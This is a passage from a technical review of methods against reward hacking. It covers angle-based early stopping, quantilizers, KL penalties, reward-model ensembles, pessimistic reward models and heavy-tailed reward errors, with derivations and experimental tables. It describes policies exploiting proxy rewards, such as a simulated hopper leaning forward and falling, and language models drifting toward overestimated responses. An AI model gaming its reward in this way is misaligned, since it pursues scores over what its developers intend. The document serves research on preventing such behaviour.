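In the example, the ratio divided by the length of the projected proxy is 1 before the path reaches the edge and 0.5 afterwards. The sine of 60° is 0.87, so the program stops at the edge, where the true return is highest along this path. Any assumed angle above 30° and up to 90° gives the same policy. At 30° or below, the program continues to c.

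If θ is at least as large as the actual angle, no step lowers the true return, and the only harm from setting θ too large is that training stops earlier than necessary. If θ is too small, the result may be as bad as training without a stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues also state that the rule finds the policy with the highest worst-case return on the path. This is true in the example, but in more dimensions the rule can stop too soon. It stops when the next step would lower the return under at least one reward in the cone, even if the policy's return under that reward is fairly high, so the worst-case return may still be rising.

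Stopping can lose true reward as well as proxy reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for c and 0 for the other two answers, which puts it at 30° to the proxy. An engineer who assumes 60° stops at a true return of 0.67, although further training would have reached 1. By Proposition 5, if both rewards have length 1, a stopped policy falls short of the best one by at most the polytope's diameter minus cos θ times the distance travelled. In the 60° example this bound is 1.41 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 1.18, while the actual shortfall is 0.47.

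A separate training method searches all policies instead of a single path. It splits a policy's projected occupancy into a part parallel to the proxy and a part perpendicular to it, and maximises

$$\lVert\mu_\parallel\rVert-\tan\theta\;\lVert\mu_\perp\rVert$$

for a projected proxy of length 1. Max-Min has the same penalty ratio if r = cos θ, but it measures length relative to the reference policy's occupancy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that every local maximum of their objective is also a global one, so training cannot get stuck at an inferior solution. In the 60° example, this method and the stopping rule choose the same policy. The researchers' experiments tested only the stopping rule.

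### How often the true return drops

To find out how common this pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues randomly generated small decision problems: grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and problems with up to 512 states and random transitions between them. In each problem they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then trained on each proxy with steadily increasing optimisation pressure.

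In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true return rose and later fell. This figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards. They blended random numbers, which is not how people design proxies. The figure also includes every drop, and most were small. It is not a rate of reward hacking, because the true return can fall from its peak and still be above its starting level.

In further experiments, proxies at larger angles produced larger drops that began earlier in training. The number of states made no significant difference, so these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger environments.

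The stopping rule prevented a drop in every case. The researchers had both rewards, so they could give the rule the actual angle between them, which an engineer would not know. The next table shows the percentage of true return the rule lost when the program trained with a gradually weakening bonus for random choices. A second training method gave similar results.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
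|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Grid | 28.8% | 21.1% |
| Grid with a preferred path | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44.5% | 44.4% |

Stopping early increased the true return by up to 62% in some runs and lost all of it in others. For runs where the true return would otherwise have dropped, the line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted implies that stopping helped on average only if the drop exceeded about a fifth of the whole range of true returns. The losses from stopping were smaller when the angle between the rewards was small. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

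### An angle over all policies and a correlation under one

The angle θ restricts the true reward over everything the program could do, while r restricts it only over what the reference policy does. In the original example with three answers, where c was worthless, r is 0.49 but the projected angle is 90°. The reference policy gives c only 10% of the time, so c has little weight in the correlation, but the angle counts all three answers equally. If the reference policy never gave c, r would be 1 even if c's true reward were −10, while the projected angle would be 145°.

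A small angle does not imply a high correlation either. If the true rewards of a, b and c are 0.1, 0 and 1, the projected angle is 35°. But the correlation is −1 under a reference policy that gives only a and b.

The two methods also measure distance differently. In the earlier table for cars stopped on a ramp, D rose from 1.3 to 15.8 as stopping became rarer under the reference policy. The Euclidean distance rises only from 0.57 to 0.71, and it stays finite even if the reference policy never stops. The stopping rule can therefore handle new behaviour, but it places no extra restriction on rare behaviour. Protection depends entirely on θ, which must be large enough to cover errors in situations nobody has observed.

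The angle is more useful in one respect, because projection removes disagreements about situations the program cannot affect. In the roadworks example, such a disagreement kept ORPO and Max-Min at the reference policy. The projected angle is zero, and the stopping rule lets the program merge promptly every time.

However, the angle depends on how the engineer describes the problem. If answer a is listed twice, as two equally worthless answers, the projected angle in the original example falls from 90° to 80°. The correlation doesn't change as long as the two copies split the original probability between them.

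Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to set θ. An engineer who learned the proxy from data can estimate the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data. An engineer who can obtain some true rewards at a cost, for example from experts, can estimate it directly. They also outline a procedure that starts with θ at 90°. Whenever the stopping rule would halt training, the engineer obtains a more accurate proxy and a smaller θ. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided that repeated refinements eventually reduce the angle to zero.

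The method also takes a lot of computation. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, so the researchers approximated steepest ascent even in their small problems. For large environments, they suggest estimating occupancies from sample runs, which can be computationally intensive and give noisy estimates.

### Sampling from the top fraction of actions

Taylor's quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together have probability q under that policy, and picks among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. It needs no angle or training path. At q = 1 it copies the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it picks the action with the highest proxy reward among those the reference policy sometimes takes.

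Let p(a) be the reference policy's probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies each probability by at most 1/q. Now let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. With q = 0.1 the limit is ten times the reference policy's cost, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains in its announcement of Taylor's work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The engineer doesn't need to know what the cost is.

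The same limit on probabilities controls the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2=\sum_a Q(a)\,\frac{Q(a)}{p(a)}-1\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}-1$$

For q = 0.1, chi-squared is therefore at most 9 and D at most 3.

No method with the same limit on cost achieves a higher proxy return than a quantilizer. If a method gave some action a probability above p(a)/q, a cost that fell only on that action would break the limit. To maximise proxy return within this bound, a method must give actions probability p(a)/q, starting with those with the highest proxy reward, until the probabilities sum to 1, as a quantilizer does.

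### Choosing the quantile

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) expresses the cost in terms of the true reward. If the proxy never understates the true reward, and overstates it by at most k on average under the reference policy, then the quantilizer's true return is at least its proxy return minus k/q.

In the original example with three answers, the proxy is wrong only about c, whose reward it overstates by 2. The reference policy gives c 10% of the time, so k = 0.2.

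| q | Probability of b | Probability of c | Proxy return | k/q | Guaranteed true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The guaranteed returns equal the actual ones here because each quantilizer gives c as often as its limit allows. The best choice is q = 0.5, with a true return of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for Max-Min at the correct r. An engineer who doesn't know k exactly would still choose q = 0.5 for any estimate of k between 0.1 and 0.6. An estimate below 0.1 leads to q = 0.1 and reward hacking.

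Taylor's limit gives a simpler way to set q. If the designers can tolerate ten times the reference policy's expected harm, they can set q to 0.1. To judge what multiple is tolerable, they need some idea of how harmful the reference policy already is. *When to use quantilization* argues that imitation is best for many reward functions. An intermediate q is best only if some fairly common actions, like answer b, are much better than average.

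The divergence limit also allows a comparison of q with r. Suppose the reference policy chooses among very many actions whose proxy rewards follow a normal distribution. The Max-Min formula then gives the following results for a single decision.

| q | D | Normalised proxy gain m | Guaranteed gain if r = 0.9 | r needed to guarantee improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
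| 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.27 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 1.75 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 2.67 | −1.78 | 0.96 |

Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.92 to the proxy gain but more than triples D. An engineer who trusts the proxy at r = 0.9 should therefore keep q above 0.01.

### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can understate the true reward. Suppose the proxy understates the reward for answer a by 2 and overstates the reward for answer c by 10. Half of the reference policy's answers are a and a tenth are c, so the two errors cancel on average and k is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 always answers c, and its true reward is 10 lower than its proxy reward. Carey proves that if errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If the proxy can understate the true reward by any amount but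 overstate it only by a limited amount, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee, and an intermediate q is never better.

Long sequences of decisions cause a different problem, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers perform poorly. If a program makes ten decisions with q = 0.1 each time, some sequences of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. To keep every sequence at most ten times as likely, q would have to be 0.79 at each decision, which allows little improvement. Ranking complete sequences avoids this, but the engineer needs enough recorded sequences to choose from.

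Carey took this approach in three simulated tasks, training networks to imitate the episodes with the highest proxy return in a set of human demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Moving forward without falling |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers |

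Programs that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, and the hopper leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers had higher true returns than these programs in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though Video Pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

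Carey points out that a quantilizer learns from only a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and that a network imitates this sample imperfectly. Small values of q probably make both problems worse. At q = 0.01, about 38 demonstrations remain for Hopper, about 9 for Mountain Car and about 4 for Video Pinball.

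## Conservatism coefficients in language-model training

Developers usually train language models on a learned proxy, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Under the usual statistical model, a response that scores one point more than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores, starting from a reference model that imitates examples of good responses.

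Several coefficients control how cautious policy optimisation is in language-model training. Some set the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and others set how much to lower scores where the reward model may be wrong. Papers use β and λ for both kinds, and a larger value means more caution in some papers and less in others.

### The KL coefficient

The standard objective subtracts a KL penalty from the average score:

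$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde{R}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Its solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response y by an exponential of the score and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde{R}(y)/\beta}$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 1.1 for β = 10, 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

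In the original example with three answers, only b is worth anything, so the true return is the probability of b, which is 0.40 under the reference policy.

| β | Probability of a | Probability of b (true return) | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 1.24 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The true return peaks at β = 1.24, and any value below 0.62 leads to reward hacking. Even the best β gives a lower true return than Max-Min at the correct correlation (0.67) or the best quantilizer (0.80). An exponential weight that favours b over a by some factor also favours c over b by the same factor, so the penalty cannot remove the worthless answer a without promoting c.

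In practice, the training software uses sampled responses to estimate the divergence and clips extreme values. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats this clipping as a separate source of error, in addition to limited sampling and a reward model that becomes less reliable as the responses drift away from its training data.

### The adversary behind the KL penalty

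Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which errors in the reward a given penalty guards against. (They write the penalty weight as 1/β, so their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient.) Suppose an adversary may subtract an amount Δ(y) from the score of each response, where a negative amount is an increase. A KL coefficient of β corresponds to an adversary who can make any changes that satisfy

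$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{\Delta/\beta}\right]\le 1$$

The proof needs only Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{\pi}\right]\le\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{\Delta/\beta}\right]\le 0$$

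The adversary can therefore lower a policy's return by at most β times its KL divergence, which equals the penalty. It reaches this limit by setting Δ = β ln(π/π_ref), which lowers the score of every response that has become more likely and raises the score of every one that has become less likely.

In the example with β = 1, the adversary's best reply to the optimal policy raises the score of a from 0 to 0.84 and lowers the scores of b and c from 1 and 2 to 0.84. Favouring one answer over another then no longer raises the expected score. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld with a reward of 5 at the goal and a penalty for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for the correct move and raised it for moves towards the water.

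A larger β gives the adversary more freedom. If the reference policy gives a response with probability p, the adversary can lower that response's score by at most β ln(1/p). With β = 1, the limit is 2.3 points for a response that appears one time in ten and 13.8 points for one that appears one time in a million. The set based on correlation is far more permissive, allowing an error of 600 standard deviations in a one-in-a-million situation when r = 0.8. A designer who relies on a KL penalty therefore assumes that the reward model's errors grow only slowly as responses become rarer.

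The guarantee also does not rule out reward hacking, which depends on the reference policy's *true* return. Training guarantees only that the new policy's true return is at least the reference policy's *proxy* return. The constraint on Δ implies that the average of Δ under the reference policy is zero or less, so the reference policy's return under any permitted reward is at least its proxy return and may be well above it.

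The example with β = 0.5 has this problem. Adding 0.93 to every true reward puts the true reward in the adversary's set without changing which policy is better. The penalised objective guarantees the new policy a return of at least 1.09, and its actual return is 1.26, so the guarantee holds. Reward hacking still occurs, because the reference policy's return is 1.33. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound avoids this problem because it applies directly to the gain over the reference policy.

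### Penalising disagreement between reward models

A KL penalty treats two equally unusual responses alike, even if the reward model is reliable for one and not for the other. To distinguish them, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and lowered the score where they disagreed. They compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of one response:

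- the mean, which makes no allowance for disagreement
- the minimum, which is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models score a response 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. The mean is 1.2 and the minimum is −2. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by k, the number of models, so the variance is 2.56. The third rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, which with λ = 0.5 gives 1.2 − 0.5 × 2.56 = −0.08.

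Taking the minimum score across models separately for each response can give a policy a lower average score than any of the models does. Suppose one model scores two responses 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. A policy that gives each response half the time has an average score of 1 according to either model, but taking the minimum for each response gives an average of 0.

Coste and colleagues followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton and used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward for measuring results. This model also labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

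One set of experiments used *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, further optimisation never lowered the true score under the minimum or the variance rule, but it eventually did under the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

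In the other experiments, the researchers trained the language model with PPO. The ensemble's minimum and variance rules reduced the decline in true score but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the decline with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the researchers needed a coefficient 20 times larger, 0.2, which lowered the final score significantly.

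Disagreement among the ensemble members helps to explain this. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance rule at λ = 0.1. Training on the mean drove the language model towards responses that some members overestimated. The value of λ mattered little within a reasonable range, unlike r in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

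### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single adversary. Let r be the score of a response (in this formula it is not a correlation), and let p be a probability distribution over its possible scores. With an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability. The adversary replaces p with another distribution Q that has a lower average, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The pessimistic score is then

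$$\min_Q\;\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

To solve this, define $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting for p gives, for any Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\ln Z$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and the pessimistic score is

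$$-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

If β is very large, any change to p costs too much and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula has the expansion

$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores and κ₃ measures their asymmetry. For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, which leaves the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest this value of λ as a default.

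The next table applies the exact formula and this Gaussian shortcut to the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Hahami and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by k − 1 instead of k, which gives a sample variance of 3.2. The last column uses Coste and colleagues' variance of 2.56.

| β | Exact formula | Shortcut, sample variance | Shortcut, variance divided by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
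| 1 | −0.46 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −6.80 | −5.20 |

The shortcut is accurate at β = 10, but at β = 0.2 it gives −6.80, far below any member's score. With the sample variance, this overshoot begins at β = 0.5. Hahami and colleagues describe the problem but still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the later terms. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

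The suggested λ also depends on Hahami and colleagues' choice to set two β coefficients equal "for simplicity", though they note that the two can differ. One determines how far the language model may move from the reference model, and the other determines the adversary's penalty for distorting the scores.

A larger KL coefficient makes training more cautious, but a larger β in the pessimistic score makes it less cautious. If the two are set equal, raising their shared value therefore strengthens one safeguard and weakens the other.

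The results of Coste and colleagues also give reason to doubt the default. They combined λ = 0.1 with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the default formula would give λ = 50. Applied to the five scores, a penalty with λ = 50 produces −158.8, compared with −1.98 from the exact formula. Hahami and colleagues supported their default with a derivation but did not test it by training a model. An engineer could keep the default formula and choose the adversary's β separately, but this would bring back the free parameter that the default was meant to remove.

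The pessimistic version, in which uncertainty lowers a score, is also a choice rather than a mathematical requirement. It is meant to prevent reward hacking. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment leads to $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, in which uncertainty raises the score. With β = 1, the five scores would then combine to 1.78 instead of −0.46.

### Mixing the nominal and worst-case objectives

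Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, make the trade-off between fidelity and robustness an explicit part of the objective:

$$J_\lambda=\lambda\,J_{\text{nominal}}+(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{worst}}$$

The first term is the ordinary objective and uses the score that the system rates most reliable. The second is the same objective with the lowest score in an ensemble. A larger λ means more trust in the proxy, the opposite of its meaning in the variance rule. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary RLHF. If, among the five scores in the example, the score rated most reliable is 2 and the lowest is −2, the combined score is 4λ − 2, which is −0.4 for λ = 0.4 and 0.4 for λ = 0.6.

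The ensemble is a single network with five output heads, each of which gives a mean and a standard deviation for the score. The method takes its nominal score from the head with the smallest standard deviation. Yan and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters for 800 steps at six values of λ between 0 and 1, and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning. The table gives the improvement in average accuracy over ordinary RLHF at the two intermediate settings.

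| λ | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.99% | 2.42% |
| 0.6 | 1.40% | 2.03% |

The more cautious setting started behind but finished ahead. Ordinary RLHF lost accuracy on some tests between steps 200 and 800, and nearly all settings below λ = 1 outperformed it. This is what one would expect if errors in the reward model do more damage as training continues. But a gain of two percent on knowledge tests is only indirect evidence about the true reward, which depends on how people would judge the responses.

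In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues compared training on the highest of the five scores with training on the lowest. Training on the lowest gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks, though progress was sometimes slower at first. They suggest that language tasks often have several good answers, so a model that misses one because of a low score can still find another.

They also replaced all scores with random numbers. Nearly all results became worse, but training on the lowest of five random numbers did less harm than training on one, partly because the lowest of five independent normal scores varies only about two thirds as much as a single score. The language model therefore receives a weaker false signal.

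Later work did not find one best rule for ensembles. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance rule on four language models, though their main experiments did not include the mixture of Yan and colleagues. They compared each method with InfoRM, their own reward model, which learns to discard information that does not help predict preferences, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The table shows InfoRM's win percentage minus its loss percentage, so lower numbers are better for the method listed. Each cell gives the result for prompts that test helpfulness, then for prompts that test harmlessness.

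| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 45 / 56 | 20 / 63 | 67 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| One reward model with KL penalty | 55 / 7 | 51 / −2 | 61 / 5 | 47 / −8 |
| Ensemble mean | 34 / 43 | 16 / 41 | 20 / 18 | 13 / 30 |
| Ensemble minimum | 26 / 33 | 15 / 37 | 40 / 37 | 29 / 36 |
| Mean minus λ × variance | 33 / 41 | 17 / 42 | 30 / 31 | 25 / 37 |

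The minimum was the best ensemble rule for both Llama models, and the mean was best for Mistral and Qwen. The KL penalty greatly improved results on harmlessness for every model, but it worsened results on helpfulness for both Llama models. A coefficient that suits one kind of prompt may therefore suit another poorly, even when the same reward model scores both.

### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

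Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrain the reward model so that the language model needs no penalty afterwards. Their method, PET, repeats the following steps:

1. Generate 64 responses to each prompt and select the one with the highest score.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a typical response from the reference model.
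3. In the same adjustment, keep the reward model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons in the dataset.

The second step reduces scores that the language model could exploit, and the third prevents the reward model from giving every good response a low score. A coefficient balances the two. Xu and colleagues weight the dataset ten times as heavily as the pessimistic term, following earlier work.

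PET was tested with a small language model, of about a billion parameters, that summarises online posts. A larger model judged how often the summaries were better than ones written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

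Removing the penalty ruined the result with the ordinary reward model but improved it with the pessimistic one. A large KL divergence also does not always indicate reward hacking, since the language model in the last row moved more than ten times as far from the reference as the one in the first row and performed about equally well. When the reward model is already pessimistic, a KL penalty excludes good policies without preventing much harm.

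PET's advantage over ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty is only 0.6 percentage points here, so the experiment shows that PET can replace the penalty on this task but doesn't show a clear improvement. The advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews with a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 and ordinary RLHF with a penalty scored 91.8. The model that measured success on this second task had also labelled the training data.

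Xu and colleagues prove that PET performs nearly as well as any policy of the same type that the dataset covers, if the reward model can represent the true reward. The proof also gives a value for the coefficient, which makes the weight on the dataset grow with the square root of the number of comparisons. But the bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where R is the largest possible score. For scores between −5 and 5, this factor is about 22,000, so the bound guarantees nothing for datasets of fewer than about a million comparisons. The proof is therefore little help in choosing the coefficient.

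Miao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward equal to γ times the distance between a response and the reference model's typical responses, measured in the internal representation of the InfoRM reward model. Responses that GPT-4 classified as reward hacking were clear outliers in this representation. On Llama 2, the new penalty won 57% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 13% against a KL penalty with the same reward model. On harmlessness, it won 30% and lost 24%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

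### Errors that ensemble members share

Every ensemble rule treats disagreement as a sign of error. If all five reward models give a worthless response a score of 2, the mean, the minimum and the unifying formula all give 2, whatever the value of β or λ.

The problem is milder when the members' errors are only partly shared. Suppose each member's error has variance τ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The expected sample variance of their scores is then (1 − ρ)τ², while the error of the mean of k members has variance τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). The table gives both variances for five members, in units of τ².

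| ρ | Disagreement between members | Actual error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

As the errors become more similar, the disagreement shrinks while the actual error grows. An engineer who knew ρ could compensate with a larger λ, but ρ cannot be determined from the scores alone. Adding members does not help much either, because the error variance of the mean never falls below ρτ².

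Ensemble members are likely to share errors when they have the same origin. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons, and Yan and colleagues used five heads of one network. If most human raters prefer long answers, every member will probably learn this preference. The mislabelled pairs that Coste and colleagues used to imitate disagreement do not test for such a shared bias. Hahami and colleagues report that Eisenstein and colleagues found shared failures in ensembles, and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the members are few or strongly correlated. Yan and colleagues propose combining reward models trained on different datasets, which should lower ρ.

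### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail even with a single, well-understood reward model if a few responses receive extremely high scores. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. When errors in the reward model cause the heavy tail, the policy's true return may be no higher than the reference model's.

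Suppose the reference model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. Their mean is 1.5 and their variance is 0.75. A new policy gives a response scoring above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The responses above t score 1.5t on average, so they add about 15 to the mean for any large t.

| t | Probability of an extreme response | Gain in average score | KL | D |
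|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

The KL divergence shrinks because the policy needs fewer extreme responses as their scores rise, and the logarithm of their rarity grows too slowly to compensate. Increasing β does not solve the problem, because a large enough t makes the penalty negligible for any β. Adjusting β during training to hold the divergence fixed does not solve it either. Kwa and colleagues argue that a language model under such a limit would gain most by making its rare exploits more severe, and that the quality of its other responses would suffer.

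The square root of the chi-squared divergence, D, moves in the opposite direction. Since m never exceeds D, a policy can raise the average of any reward with finite variance by at most D standard deviations. A limit on D therefore limits how far errors can inflate the score, even if their distribution has a heavy tail. It no longer does so if the variance is infinite, as it would be if scores exceeded t with probability 1/t². ORPO and Max-Min would accept the policy in the first row only if the assumed correlation were above 0.985, and the policy in the second row only if it were above 0.9985.

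*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for Rényi divergences of order above 1. Any fixed limit on such a divergence rules out unlimited inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + D²), where D² is the chi-squared divergence, so each can be computed from the other.

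Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the true return without limit. For example, suppose the score is the sum of a true reward and an independent error, both normal with variance 1. The optimal policy then raises the average true reward and the average error by 1/β each, so half of the gain in score comes from higher true reward.

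The shape of the tail also matters for quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues studied a program that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among the responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the reference level, because almost all the selected responses then have high scores due to their errors.

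Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. Tens of thousands of scores for random and generated text looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average score, so a KL penalty would easily prevent that exploit. They warn that future reward models may behave differently, and note that a bounded or light-tailed reward function would remove this danger.

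The favourable result for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent, so light tails alone do not make the KL penalty sufficient. In the example with three answers, the largest error is only 2, but it falls entirely on a worthless answer, and any KL coefficient below 0.62 leads to reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues consider independence unlikely in real reward models and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

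## Setting the parameter from a sample of true rewards

Engineers who cannot observe the true reward during training can often obtain a sample of it. A traffic planner can rate a few hundred recorded situations, and a large language model can grade responses that a small reward model has scored. Engineers can use these labels before training to estimate how far to trust the proxy, or afterwards to compare the results of several parameter settings.

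### Estimating r from labelled pairs

For r, Liu and colleagues suggest running the reference policy, obtaining the true reward for n of the state-action pairs it visits, and calculating the sample correlation:

$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(\tilde R_i-\bar{\tilde R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\tilde R_i-\bar{\tilde R})^2}}$$

A second sample would give a somewhat different answer. To measure this uncertainty they use Fisher's z-transformation, which stretches the scale of correlations so that the sampling error has nearly the same size everywhere:

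$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+\hat r}{1-\hat r},\qquad \text{standard error of } z\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

A correlation estimate of 0.6 gives z = 0.693. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 1/√47 = 0.146, so the 95% interval for z is 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or 0.407 to 0.979. Converting the endpoints back with $r=(e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ gives a 95% interval for r of 0.39 to 0.75.

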